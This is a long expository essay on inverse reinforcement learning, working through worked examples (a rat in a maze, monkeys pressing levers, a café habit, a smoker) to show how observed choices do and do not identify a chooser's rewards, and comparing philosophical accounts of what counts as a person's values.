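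Consider the rat at the junction again. It can turn left for 1 drop, or right into the chamber, where one lever gives 3 drops and the other nothing. A rat that maximises juice plus entropy, with τ at 1 and no discounting, presses the good lever 95 per cent of the time. The chamber is worth 3.05 to it, so it turns right 89 per cent of the time. All three reward functions in this table produce exactly that behaviour:

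| Action | Juice only | Likes turning right | Log of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | 1 | −2.17 |
| Turn right | 0 | 2 | −0.12 |
| Press the good lever | 3 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Press the bad lever | 0 | −2 | −3.05 |

The second reward function takes 2 drops away from each lever and adds them to the right turn. The rat gains 2 as it goes into the chamber and loses 2 on the way out, whichever lever it presses, so none of its choices change. This is an example of potential shaping. The observer assigns each state a potential Φ, which can be any number, and changes the reward to

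R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Here Φ is 2 in the chamber and 0 everywhere else.

The third reward function uses each state's own value as its potential, so the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the rat takes it. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version for policies that give every action some probability. For any values an observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. The rat has two states with two actions each, so the observer must infer four rewards. The policy supplies only two independent numbers, one for each state, leaving two degrees of freedom.

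A perfect fit in a single environment is therefore no evidence that the chooser was maximising anything. Inverse reinforcement learning would also fit a reward function to the child who takes oranges out of repetition, as long as she occasionally takes the apple.

Recent papers extend this result without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for more general spaces of states and actions, and adds that the choices place no limits on rewards for things that never happen under the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that better statistics cannot help because two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour also produce the same data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one reward from the compatible set and estimates that. The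 estimate then has a definite target, but that target need not be the chooser's own reward.

Some algorithms infer Q before they infer R. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) proved in *IQ-Learn* that, for a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function. Their algorithm learns Q from demonstrations and calculates R from it. On standard benchmarks, the inferred rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. But this Q is part of the observer's model, so the algorithm's success does not show that the demonstrator computed Q.

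### Changing the maze

The three reward functions lead to different predictions once the maze changes. Suppose the right turn now leads to the chamber only half the time, and otherwise the trial ends with nothing. If the rat cares only about juice, it should turn right 63 per cent of the time. If turning right is worth 2 drops in itself, the figure is 82 per cent. If the reward is the log of the policy, the figure stays at 89 per cent.

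These differences arise because the observer treated the extra 2 drops as a reward for turning. If the rat instead receives them for arriving in the chamber, it gets them only half the time, and the prediction is 63 per cent again. In 1999, Ng and colleagues showed that shaping of this kind, which depends on the state the chooser reaches, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. An observer who has watched only the original maze cannot tell whether the rat is rewarded for turning or for arriving.

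Watching the rat in both mazes removes most of the ambiguity. Let c be the value of being in the chamber, and d the immediate reward for turning right minus the reward for turning left. The log-ratios at the junction give

original maze: d + c = 2.05

new maze: d + c/2 = 0.52

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that c is about 3.05 and d is −1, so the left turn gives 1 drop more than the right turn. Adding c to the log-probability of each lever then gives rewards of 3 and 0. The observer thus recovers the rewards in the chamber and the difference in reward between the two turns.

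Observations of a second rat could replace those from the second maze. If this rat had the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5, the chamber would count for half as much at the junction, and the rat would turn right 63 per cent of the time in the original maze.

Cao and colleagues proved that both methods work in general. If two choosers are assumed to share a reward function but differ enough in their discount factors or environments, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "enough" means. The method fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and a different one in the second can produce the same function. The rat's mazes do not quite differ enough. Adding the same amount to the reward for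 both turns does not change the rat's choices in either maze, because the rat always starts at the junction and never returns to it during a trial. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and also considers two choosers who differ only in their discount factors.

The choice model is testable because there may be no reward function that fits the behaviour. If the rat pressed the good lever 95 per cent of the time in one maze and 70 per cent in the other, no single reward function could explain both rates, since the chamber is the same in both mazes.

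In practice, the two environments also have to differ substantially, because observers always estimate policies with some error. Suppose the right turn in the new maze leads to the chamber 95 per cent of the time instead of half. The two equations then differ by only c/20, so an error of 0.05 in one log-ratio changes the estimate of c by one drop. If the turn leads there half the time, the same error changes the estimate by a tenth of a drop. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their theorem.

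The larger assumption is that the rat adapts. A rat that stores a policy may keep turning right 89 per cent of the time when the maze first changes. The observer would find that d + c equals d + c/2, so c is 0, and would conclude that the rat likes turning right for its own sake. The inferred reward would be the log of the policy. It would describe the rat's choices in both mazes but would not include the juice that trained the rat. If the rat retrains for juice and variety, as before, until its behaviour settles, it will turn right 63 per cent of the time and the observer can recover the original reward.

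When observers cannot change the environment, economists often assume a reward for one action in each state. For example, if we assume that the bad lever gives the rat a reward of 0, its log-probability of −3.05 implies that the chamber is worth 3.05. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, described by Rawat and Rust, assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of 0. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption like this still fits the behaviour perfectly but can make the predictions wrong. If the rat finds the bad lever unpleasant, with a reward of −2, the chamber is worth only 1.05.

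Some predictions don't depend on which reward function is correct. All three functions in the table predict that the rat would turn right 74 per cent of the time if the left turn in the original maze gave one more drop. They agree because the extra drop reduces the right turn's advantage at the junction by 1 without changing where the turns lead or what happens there.

### New menus and lotteries

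A chooser that always takes the best option reveals very little from one menu, but more if the researcher changes the menu. Suppose a monkey always presses the third lever. If the researcher removes that lever, the monkey presses the fourth, and if the researcher removes the fourth too, it presses the second. These choices show the order of the monkey's preferences. The researcher can then put the third and fourth levers back and add a tiny amount of juice to the fourth. If the monkey switches to the fourth, the two were almost equally good.

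Lotteries can turn the order into a cardinal scale. The researcher offers the monkey a choice between the second lever and a gamble that pays 3 drops with probability p and 1 drop otherwise. The gamble averages 1 + 2p drops, so a monkey that maximises juice switches to it when p passes 0.5. The second lever's value must therefore lie halfway between the values of the first and the third. Stauffer and colleagues built their monkeys' utility curves from gambles in much the same way. With enough lotteries, a chooser that always takes the best option reveals as much as a softmax chooser does from a single menu.

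Inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the same reward function governs old and new choices. This is reasonable for an animal that computes values when it sees the options, but a monkey that stores only a policy has no learned tendency to choose or reject a gamble it has never seen. Even if the researcher only removes one of four familiar levers, the monkey's tendencies for the other three may be left over from chance events early in training.

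The policy can extend to new menus in two ways. The monkey might retrain on every new menu, which could take hundreds of trials for each gamble. It would then settle on whichever option gives more reward on average, and the switch at 0.5 would reveal the reward that trained it. Or its policy might respond to features that old and new options share, such as the number of drops on a screen. The observer would then also need to know how the monkey generalises from those features, because a strange response to a gamble could come from the generalisation rather than the reward.

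Carrying over to a new menu is easier when the menu only drops an option. If a softmax chooser loses the third lever, it should press the first, second and fourth with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The monkey that trained for juice and variety would press them with the same probabilities without retraining, because its tendencies are already spaced correctly.

Inverse reinforcement learning has more difficulty comparing options from separate menus. In the experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, an observer could not have worked out from choices within the original pairs how symbols from different pairs compared. From people's later choices between pairs, the observer would have ranked a losing symbol above a winning one.

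### What a worm seeks

IRL can also infer a value function for animals with very simple nervous systems, such as the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A worm that has lived at a constant temperature with food later moves towards that temperature, while one that has lived there without food moves away. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) applied IRL to the paths of worms on a surface that was warmer at one end.

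The penalty in their choice model, which the worm pays for departing from its natural drift, does the same job as entropy in the lever example. If we ignore discounting, the best policy is

P(next state) ∝ P₀(next state) × exp(V(next state))

where P₀ is the probability under drift. Suppose a drifting worm would be equally likely to end up slightly warmer or slightly cooler, but real worms end up warmer 73 per cent of the time. The warmer state then has a value about 1 higher.

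Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the behaviour of fed worms depended on both the temperature and how fast it was changing. Their value function explained why the worms headed towards a particular temperature and why they moved along lines of constant temperature. The behaviour of starved worms depended on the temperature but not on its rate of change.

A worm could reach the temperature it grew up in without computing a value. It would only have to turn less often while the temperature around it was getting closer to that one, and more often while it was getting further away. An observer could still fit a value function to its path.

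The method also estimates the value of each state first, which combines the reward there with the rewards the worm can reach from it. On a surface with a different pattern of temperatures, the same state could lead to different places and so have a different value. Sanghvi and colleagues mention this weakness in a related method that estimates values directly. To predict what worms would do on a new surface, researchers would have to separate the reward from the value, which requires further assumptions, such as that the reward depends only on the worm's current state.

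The inferred function was still useful because it showed which information the worms' movements depended on. Yamaguchi and colleagues also applied the method to worms with defective temperature-sensing neurons to study how those neurons contribute to each strategy. That comparison works whether or not any neuron in the worm represents value.

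## How a wrong model of the chooser misleads the inference

An observer who knows every choice probability exactly can still infer the wrong reward if the choice model is wrong. Suppose a woman has lunch at one of two café chains, A and B. Lunch at B is worth 0.5 more to her, but she has gone to A for years, and the habit adds 1.5 to A's score when she chooses. (On the earlier scale, where habit strength runs from 0 to 1, this could be a strength of 0.75 with a weight of 2.) If she chooses by softmax at a temperature of 1, then

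P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.5 − 0.5))) = 0.73

An observer who ignores the habit concludes that lunch at A is worth 1 more than lunch at B. Watching her for longer would only make the observer more confident of this.

A reasonable test may not reveal the mistake. If B adds a free dessert worth 1 to her, the observer predicts that she will choose each chain half the time. She does, because both scores are now 1.5. The observer's predictions fail only where the habit no longer applies. In a foreign city where nothing triggers the habit, she chooses B 62 per cent of the time without the dessert, while the observer predicts 27 per cent.

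An observer who knew her history could add a habit term to the choice model and estimate its size. As in the experiments on repetition, this works best if she once had to repeat a choice for reasons other than taste, for example because B was closed for a year.

Learning that depends on context can mislead an observer in a similar way. The model that Palminteri and colleagues fitted subtracts each pair's average from its outcomes. In that model, a symbol that lost 12.5 cents on average ended up with a learned value of 4.5 cents, and one that won 12.5 cents ended up with −4.5. An observer who takes later choices between the two as a measure of value would infer that the losing symbol is worth 9 cents more, when it is actually worth 25 cents less. The 34-cent error is the difference between the two averages that people had subtracted, so an observer who knew those averages could correct it.

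With cyclic preferences, there is no fixed reward for each option to find. Take the three gambles that form a circle under the priority heuristic, and suppose a noisy chooser takes A over B, B over C and C over A 73 per cent of the time each. Softmax choice at a temperature of 1 would require

R(A) − R(B) = 1

R(B) − R(C) = 1

R(C) − R(A) = 1

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 3, so no rewards can satisfy the equations. The best-fitting rewards are equal for all three gambles, and an observer who reported them without checking the fit would conclude that this person is indifferent. If the observer had seen only A against B and B against C, the inferred rewards would fit those choices perfectly, but they would predict that the person takes A over C 88 per cent of the time instead of the true 27 per cent.

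The observer could fit the circular choices by letting each gamble's reward depend on the alternative, but that model would predict nothing about a new pair. If each gamble's reward is fixed, the observer will at least see a poor fit after observing all three pairs, whereas the café habit produces no poor fit to notice.

A biased chooser can also be more informative than a rational one, if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational chooser moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward.

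### How much error the inference tolerates

Every choice model is a simplification, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors are harmless for the standard models. An observer who assumes softmax choice still identifies the best policies if the real chooser takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. The woman with the café habit does not meet this condition, because she goes to A more often although B is better. If her habit added only 0.3 to A's score, she would go to B 55 per cent of the time. The observer would then infer a difference of 0.2 instead of 0.5, but would still rank B first.

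Sometimes an observer needs to rank all policies, not just find the best one. Someone ordering lunch for the woman might have to choose between her second favourite dish and a gamble on her favourite, and the better choice depends on how far apart the rewards are. An observer using the softmax model is guaranteed to recover the full ranking only if the temperature is the model's only error. A wrong temperature scales all the reward differences by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

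The model of perfect choice implies that everything the chooser does is one of the best options, so a woman who visits both chains must like them equally.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later asked whether a small error in the assumed behaviour leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They compared reward functions by how those functions rank policies, ignoring their overall size. By this measure, a small error in behaviour can lead to a large one in reward under softmax choice, or under any other model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. Suppose the woman has no habit and B is worth only 0.02 more to her than the alternative. Under softmax choice, she goes to B 50.5 per cent of the time, and an observer who records 49.5 per cent would infer that B is worth less.

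In that example the mistake does her almost no harm, since the two lunches are nearly equal. An error in the discount factor can do more harm. Suppose the rat at the junction does not discount the future, but the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99. The observer could add 990 drops to the reward for entering the chamber and subtract 1,000 from the reward for pressing either lever. These changes cancel out for the observer, because a loss of 1,000 drops one step later counts as a loss of 990. They leave the rat with a loss of 10 drops, which is enough to make the left turn better.

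Skalse and Abate proved that failures like this can occur however small the error is in the discount factor or in the assumptions about where actions lead. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so this is a realistic concern. But the proof allows rewards of any size, including absurd ones like the 1,000 drops in this example. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

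### One policy, many planners

If the standard choice models are all wrong, an observer might try to infer the choice model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of a person's biases and mistakes. For a monkey that always presses the third of four levers, each of these pairs fits:

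| Planner | Rewards for the four levers |
|---|---|
| Takes the best lever, or the earliest if several tie | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Takes the worst lever, or the earliest if several tie | −1, −2, −3, −3 |
| Takes the best lever | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Takes the worst lever | 0, 0, −1, 0 |
| Presses the third lever whatever the rewards | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Watching the monkey in more environments would not settle the matter, because a rational animal with one reward function and an anti-rational animal with the negative of that function behave identically in every maze. Observing the rat in two mazes revealed its rewards only because the observer already knew how the rat chose.

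When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy with one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
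2. A short program can turn the policy into a pair that explains nothing, such as a planner that follows the policy whatever the rewards. These empty pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program. The intended pair and its negative are about equally simple.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer than the empty pairs, because its planner has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, in one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

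Armstrong and Mindermann present this last point as a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended pair is very short. The problem of the negative is harder to avoid, because even someone who doubts that realistic accounts are so complex needs a reason other than simplicity to reject the anti-rational monkey.

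### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about reasonable goals and behaviour, which they did not learn from observation alone. For example, an observer might assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This assumption rules out the anti-rational monkey, but not the monkey with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0.

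Knowing how the chooser works could also help us infer what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing as if he has that pair. She matches his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. Her decision fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it bets when it expects to win or to lose.

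An observer might therefore learn something from brain recordings that can't be inferred from choices. But reading Alice's program helps only if we know what its variables stand for. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they ask whether a neuron in the orbitofrontal cortex represents the value of grape juice or a preference for it.

In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) argue that behaviour depends on beliefs as well as values, so an observer needs independent evidence about one of them. They propose using knowledge of feelings and bodily states. They would begin with the roundworm because they think its movements respond to present stimuli rather than predictions, which would remove beliefs about the future from the problem. The proposal has not yet been tested.

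### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. One of their examples is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who ignores the student's optimism might infer that the student likes losing sleep and missing deadlines.

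The simulations covered 12 kinds of chooser moving around small grid mazes. Some were perfectly rational, while others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the 12 kinds also chose noisily. A neural network learned how the choosers turned rewards into moves, on the assumption that each chooser planned the same way in every maze.

That assumption does not exclude the anti-rational chooser, so the researchers added one of two others. In one version, they told the network the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained it to imitate a rational chooser. They then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards:

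| Method | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all choosers |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting from a rational chooser | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias without either aid | 2.6% |

The version with neither aid inferred almost useless rewards but predicted behaviour better. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of a rational chooser's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a rational chooser. Accurate predictions, even in new mazes, are therefore weak evidence that an observer has found the right rewards.

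Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because the neural network planned imprecisely. For a rational chooser, an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98.1 per cent of the maximum, while the network, given some known rewards, reached 86.9 per cent. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages are more favourable to learning the bias, because the exact planner averaged only 71.9 per cent across all choosers and fell to 8.7 per cent for a softmax chooser.

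It is less clear whether the approach would work for habits. The woman's café habit depends on where she has eaten before, so she might choose differently in two identical situations. The network would need her history as well as a map of the cafés. The experiment also used only simulated choosers, whose true rewards the researchers knew.

### Inferring reward from learning

If rewards train a policy, an observer can learn more about the rewards from the training than from the finished policy. The monkey that learned from juice alone ends up always pressing the third lever. An observer cannot tell from this how much juice the other levers give, but could have found out by watching the training.

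In the earlier example, where the learning rate α is 0.4 and the baseline B is 2.25 drops, the first press of the third lever raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.31 and lowers each of the others to 0.23. The log of the ratio between the third lever and any other therefore rises from 0 to 0.3. When all the levers start out equally likely, the policy-gradient rule implies that

change in log(π(pressed lever) / π(other lever)) = α(R − B)

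The observer divides 0.3 by 0.4 and finds that the reward was 0.75 drops above the baseline, so it was 3 drops. If the monkey had pressed the first lever instead, the log-ratio would have fallen by 0.5, which implies a reward of 1 drop. Because the size of each update depends on the amount of juice, one press of each lever from the same starting policy would reveal all four payoffs.

Jacq and colleagues introduced this kind of inference in 2019. They assumed that the learner values variety as well as reward and improves its policy at every step. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, dropped the requirement of steady improvement and assumed only that the learner follows the slope of expected reward:

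θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α ∇J(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, such as the monkey's four tendencies, and ∇J is the slope of expected total reward. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as drops of juice and minutes of warmth. For each feature, the observer works out how the policy would have changed if only that feature mattered. The observer then looks for the weights that best reproduce the actual change.

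The method was tested on a simulated learner in a grid with five areas, each with its own reward. The observer needed only one update to recover the rewards when it could estimate the slopes accurately, and several when it had less data. The method also recovered the rewards of a learner that used Q-learning, even though Q-learning does not follow the slope directly.

The lever example suggests why this can work. In the earlier Q-learner, the same press raises the third lever's value by 0.3, so with softmax choice at a temperature of 1, the log-ratio also rises by 0.3. The observer infers the right payoff without knowing whether the monkey stores values or a policy, though the two kinds of learner diverge after further presses.

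### What the observer must know about the learning rule

Some mistakes about the learning rule are harmless. If the observer assumes a learning rate of 0.8 when the true rate is 0.4, every inferred difference between levers is half its true size, but the proportions are right. If the monkey uses no baseline and the observer assumes one of 2.25, every inferred payoff is 2.25 drops too high, but the differences between levers are still correct.

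A learning rate that changes from press to press is a bigger problem, because a large update could then come from either a large reward or a temporary rise in the learning rate. This may have happened in the mice that learned to collect water, since dopamine seemed to control how much they learned on each trial. An observer who assumed a constant rate could mistake the effect of a dopamine burst for the effect of a better outcome.

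Learning by repetition would also mislead the observer. Suppose the monkey becomes more likely to repeat whatever it does, and the first press of each lever raises that lever's log-ratio by 0.4. The observer would infer that every lever gives 1 drop more than the baseline, whether it gives 1 drop or 3. If the monkey learns from both reward and repetition, and its habits start equally strong, repetition adds the same 0.4 to the first update for each lever. The inferred payoffs are then all 1 drop too high, but the differences between them are correct. In this case, the observer can separate reward from habit by watching the monkey learn, which was not possible from the woman's settled choices between cafés.

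If the monkey learned only from comparisons and changed its tendencies by a fixed amount each time, its updates would show which outcome it preferred but not by how much.

The observer also has to estimate the policy before and after an update from individual choices alone. Detecting a change of 0.3 in the log-ratio would take roughly 450 presses before the update and 450 after it. A computer program can keep its policy fixed for that many choices, but an animal keeps learning, so its policy changes while the observer is measuring it.

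*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) handles a policy that changes during learning by grouping neighbouring attempts at a task and treating each group as if it came from one policy. Larger groups contain more data, but the policy changes more within them, so the approach works best when learning is slow. The reward function can be more complicated than a weighted sum of known features, but the observer must know the agent's learning rate and learning rule, which in this case is REINFORCE. The paper tests the method on simple simulated navigation tasks.

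These methods stop working once learning is complete. Ramponi and colleagues note that the slope is zero when the policy is optimal, so there are no more updates to learn from. To study a well-trained monkey, a researcher would have to change the payoffs and start it learning again. Even then, the first updates would be hard to detect, because a policy learner with a strong preference for one lever hardly changes after a single unrewarded press.

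## Whether the recovered quantity is what a person values

Suppose a man smokes at nine out of ten coffee breaks. He has wanted to stop for years, and cigarettes no longer give him much pleasure. An observer who assumes softmax choice at a temperature of 1 infers that smoking is worth 2.2 more to him than going without. That number predicts how often he smokes, but whether it is the value he places on smoking depends on what we mean by value.

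### Value as a good description

For an economist in Friedman's tradition, the 2.2 is the man's value because it describes what he does. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this position against neuroeconomics in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that economic models make no claims about the brain, so evidence about the brain cannot refute them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a broader version, the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps predict it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, built a mathematical framework inspired by it. In their framework, a theorist knows how a robot would respond to any series of inputs. She imagines an environment the robot might believe it is in, and an event that would count as success. If the robot's behaviour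 gives it the best possible chance of at least one success in that environment, she may attribute those beliefs and that goal to it. In IRL, the observer usually knows the environment and infers only the reward, but this theorist has to supply both the environment and the goal.

McGregor and colleagues proved that every system has at least one such interpretation. If the system is deterministic, the theorist can always find an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. For example, she can say the robot believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. Random behaviour can never be the only optimal behaviour in this framework, because a random mix of behaviours does no better than the best behaviour in the mix. The monkey that trained for juice and variety differs only because its training goal rewards randomness itself.

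Their framework also shows how a wrong guess about an agent's goal leads to a wrong guess about its beliefs. Suppose an agent's first step succeeds with probability 0.9, which puts it in situation X, and otherwise fails, which puts it in situation Y. The agent can't tell which situation it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. If the agent needs only one success, it should take B, because in X it already has one. An observer who thinks it wants as many successes as possible will conclude from this choice that it believes it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

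McGregor and colleagues see the large number of permissible interpretations as a strength, since Dennett also held that the observer chooses how to interpret a system. But they have no way yet to judge one interpretation better than another. They suspect that accounting for a system's limited memory and computing power would help.

An as-if theorist can prefer descriptions that are simple and keep working in new circumstances. A model with a separate habit term would have predicted the café customer's choices abroad better than one without it. So an economist who never looks at a brain could have good reason to split the smoker's 2.2 into a habit and a value. But defining value as whatever describes choice well does not settle which part to call value.

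### Value as a cause

Realists hold that a value is something in the chooser that helps to cause the choice. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) takes values to be psychological facts and represents each one as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. On this view, an observer can be wrong about someone's values even when the observer's explanation fits that person's choices perfectly. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, two explanations fit his choice, and at most one is true. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna.

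A realist would therefore let evidence about the brain, or about how behaviour responds to change, overturn what IRL infers. If the smoker kept lighting cigarettes after someone swapped them for nicotine-free ones that made him feel slightly sick, his behaviour would not reflect what a cigarette is now worth to him, and a realist would stop calling the 2.2 his value. But the habit that makes him light up is also a cause of his choice, so the realist needs a further condition, perhaps that a value must change when the worth of the outcome changes.

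Some neuroeconomists want to define economic choice by its neural mechanism. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, argues that Padoa-Schioppa's good-based model would draw the boundary of economic choice arbitrarily. Someone might choose between a Nebbiolo and a Negramaro by reading a wine list, or by picking up both bottles and reading the labels. Her neurons might represent the wines independently of her movements in the first case but not in the second. The neural definition would then count only the choice from the list as economic, although she is choosing between the same two wines in both cases.

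Petracca also draws on the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, who argues that neural measures of utility have made the concept less definite. Economists already distinguished the utility that represents a person's choices from the utility of how an outcome feels. Neuroscientists have added a third kind, measured in the brain, without settling how it relates to the other two. The smoker still chooses the cigarette but has mostly stopped enjoying it, so a value signal in his brain could match either his choices or his enjoyment.

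These are good objections to defining value as a neural signal. They are weaker objections to using neural evidence to choose between psychological explanations. A researcher could learn from recordings that habit drives the man's smoking without claiming that value is just the firing of certain neurons.

### Value as what trained the choice

Another view is that a person's values lie in the rewards that shaped their behaviour. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat stimuli as having certain values for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social interactions have positive values, while injury and illness have negative ones. People have to learn to value ice cream, books, sports and particular friends. Butlin calls the reward function a person's most fundamental values, because people learn their other values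 from it and would have learned different ones in different circumstances.

What IRL infers from adult choices may be quite different from this innate function. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. In his account, the total value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summing over the outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is what o is worth in itself. The impact on x is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o does not. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0. She thinks her chance of flu is 10 per cent with the vaccine and 40 per cent without it. The expected values are −1 and −4, so the vaccination has an impact of 3. It is worth nothing in itself, so V is also 3.

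An observer who sees only that Miriam gets vaccinated might assign a reward of 3 to vaccination itself. De Font-Reaulx concludes that IRL, strictly speaking, recovers people's preferences and not the reward function that helped to produce them. His conclusion holds for an observer whose model leaves out the flu. If the model includes the flu, the observer could assign the reward to either vaccination or staying well, and would need a second environment to decide between them, as with the rat that might like turning right or might like arriving in the chamber. A year when the vaccine didn't work would be such an environment. Miriam would skip the vaccine that year, so the observer could assign the reward to staying well.

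### Value as something people construct

Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people construct preferences when asked for them, which supports a more sceptical view. A constructivist can accept that the observer has accurately summarised a person's answers to one set of questions, but denies that those answers reflected a stable quantity that other questions could also measure. An as-if theorist takes no position on whether such a quantity exists.

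### The smoker and the untried choice

A second test of these views, after the smoker, is the case of a woman whose illness threatens both her sight and her hearing. Her doctors can save only one, and she has never had to make a choice like this.

| View | The smoker | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| As-if | values smoking, at least at coffee breaks | has no value on record, though a model of her other choices may predict one |
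| Realist | values smoking only if its present worth to him helps to cause the choice | values whichever sense she would judge more important, if anything about her settles this |
| Reward-based | values the effects of nicotine that trained him | values whichever life would bring her more reward |
| Constructivist | wants different things at different moments | has no preference until she forms one |

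Suppose the smoker also throws away his cigarettes most evenings and buys more in the morning. An as-if theorist can fit this behaviour too, by giving cigarettes a positive reward at coffee breaks and a negative one in the evening. But under those rewards, neither action is a mistake. If the man says that he didn't really want the last cigarette, the theorist can only treat the remark as more behaviour to explain.

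A realist can separate a smoker's habit from what the smoker wants, but craving makes this harder. Unlike a habit, a craving may grow and shrink with how much good the next cigarette would do him, so it could meet the realist's condition for a value. The smoker would then value both smoking and stopping. Brain recordings might show which of these values usually determines what he does, but not which he would endorse.

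The reward-based view puts nicotine closer to a smoker's fundamental values than his wish to stop, which he may have learned from a doctor. That wish is still related to reward, since the innate reward function gives illness a negative value. But if repetition alone now keeps the habit going, the reward that trained it may no longer be present. The view also oddly implies that heroin would serve most people's fundamental values, even if they have never tried it and never want to, because it would strongly activate their reward systems.

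The constructivist can easily explain why the man wants a cigarette in the morning and not in the evening, but has a harder time explaining why, for years, the wish to stop has come back whenever he has thought about it. Experiments on preference reversal do not show that he constructs such a persistent wish anew each time.

De Font-Reaulx has a simpler example for choices a person has never faced. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so his behaviour has never shown that he would mind one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have one. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx thinks an AI could predict people's values in the same way, by working out how an outcome would affect other things they value. He contrasts this with Spotify, which predicts whether someone will like a band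 from the tastes of other listeners. That method needs precedents, and there are none for an entirely new technology or catastrophe.

The scorpion case is easy because nearly everything a person cares about counts against it. In the woman's case, some of her other values favour one sense and some favour the other. She may love reading, music, conversation and walking alone, but knowing this does not tell us how much of one she would give up for another. If her brain can value unfamiliar options when she first meets them, as Padoa-Schioppa claims, it may supply an answer. But Gardner's rats needed practice to settle their preference between two familiar foods they had not compared before. If people are similar, her existing values might favour one sense only weakly, or not at all.

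A realist should then accept that some untried choices have no existing answer. A constructivist should accept that others do have one, since everyone would reject the scorpion however we asked. They would still disagree about how many important choices are like the scorpion and how many are like the woman's.

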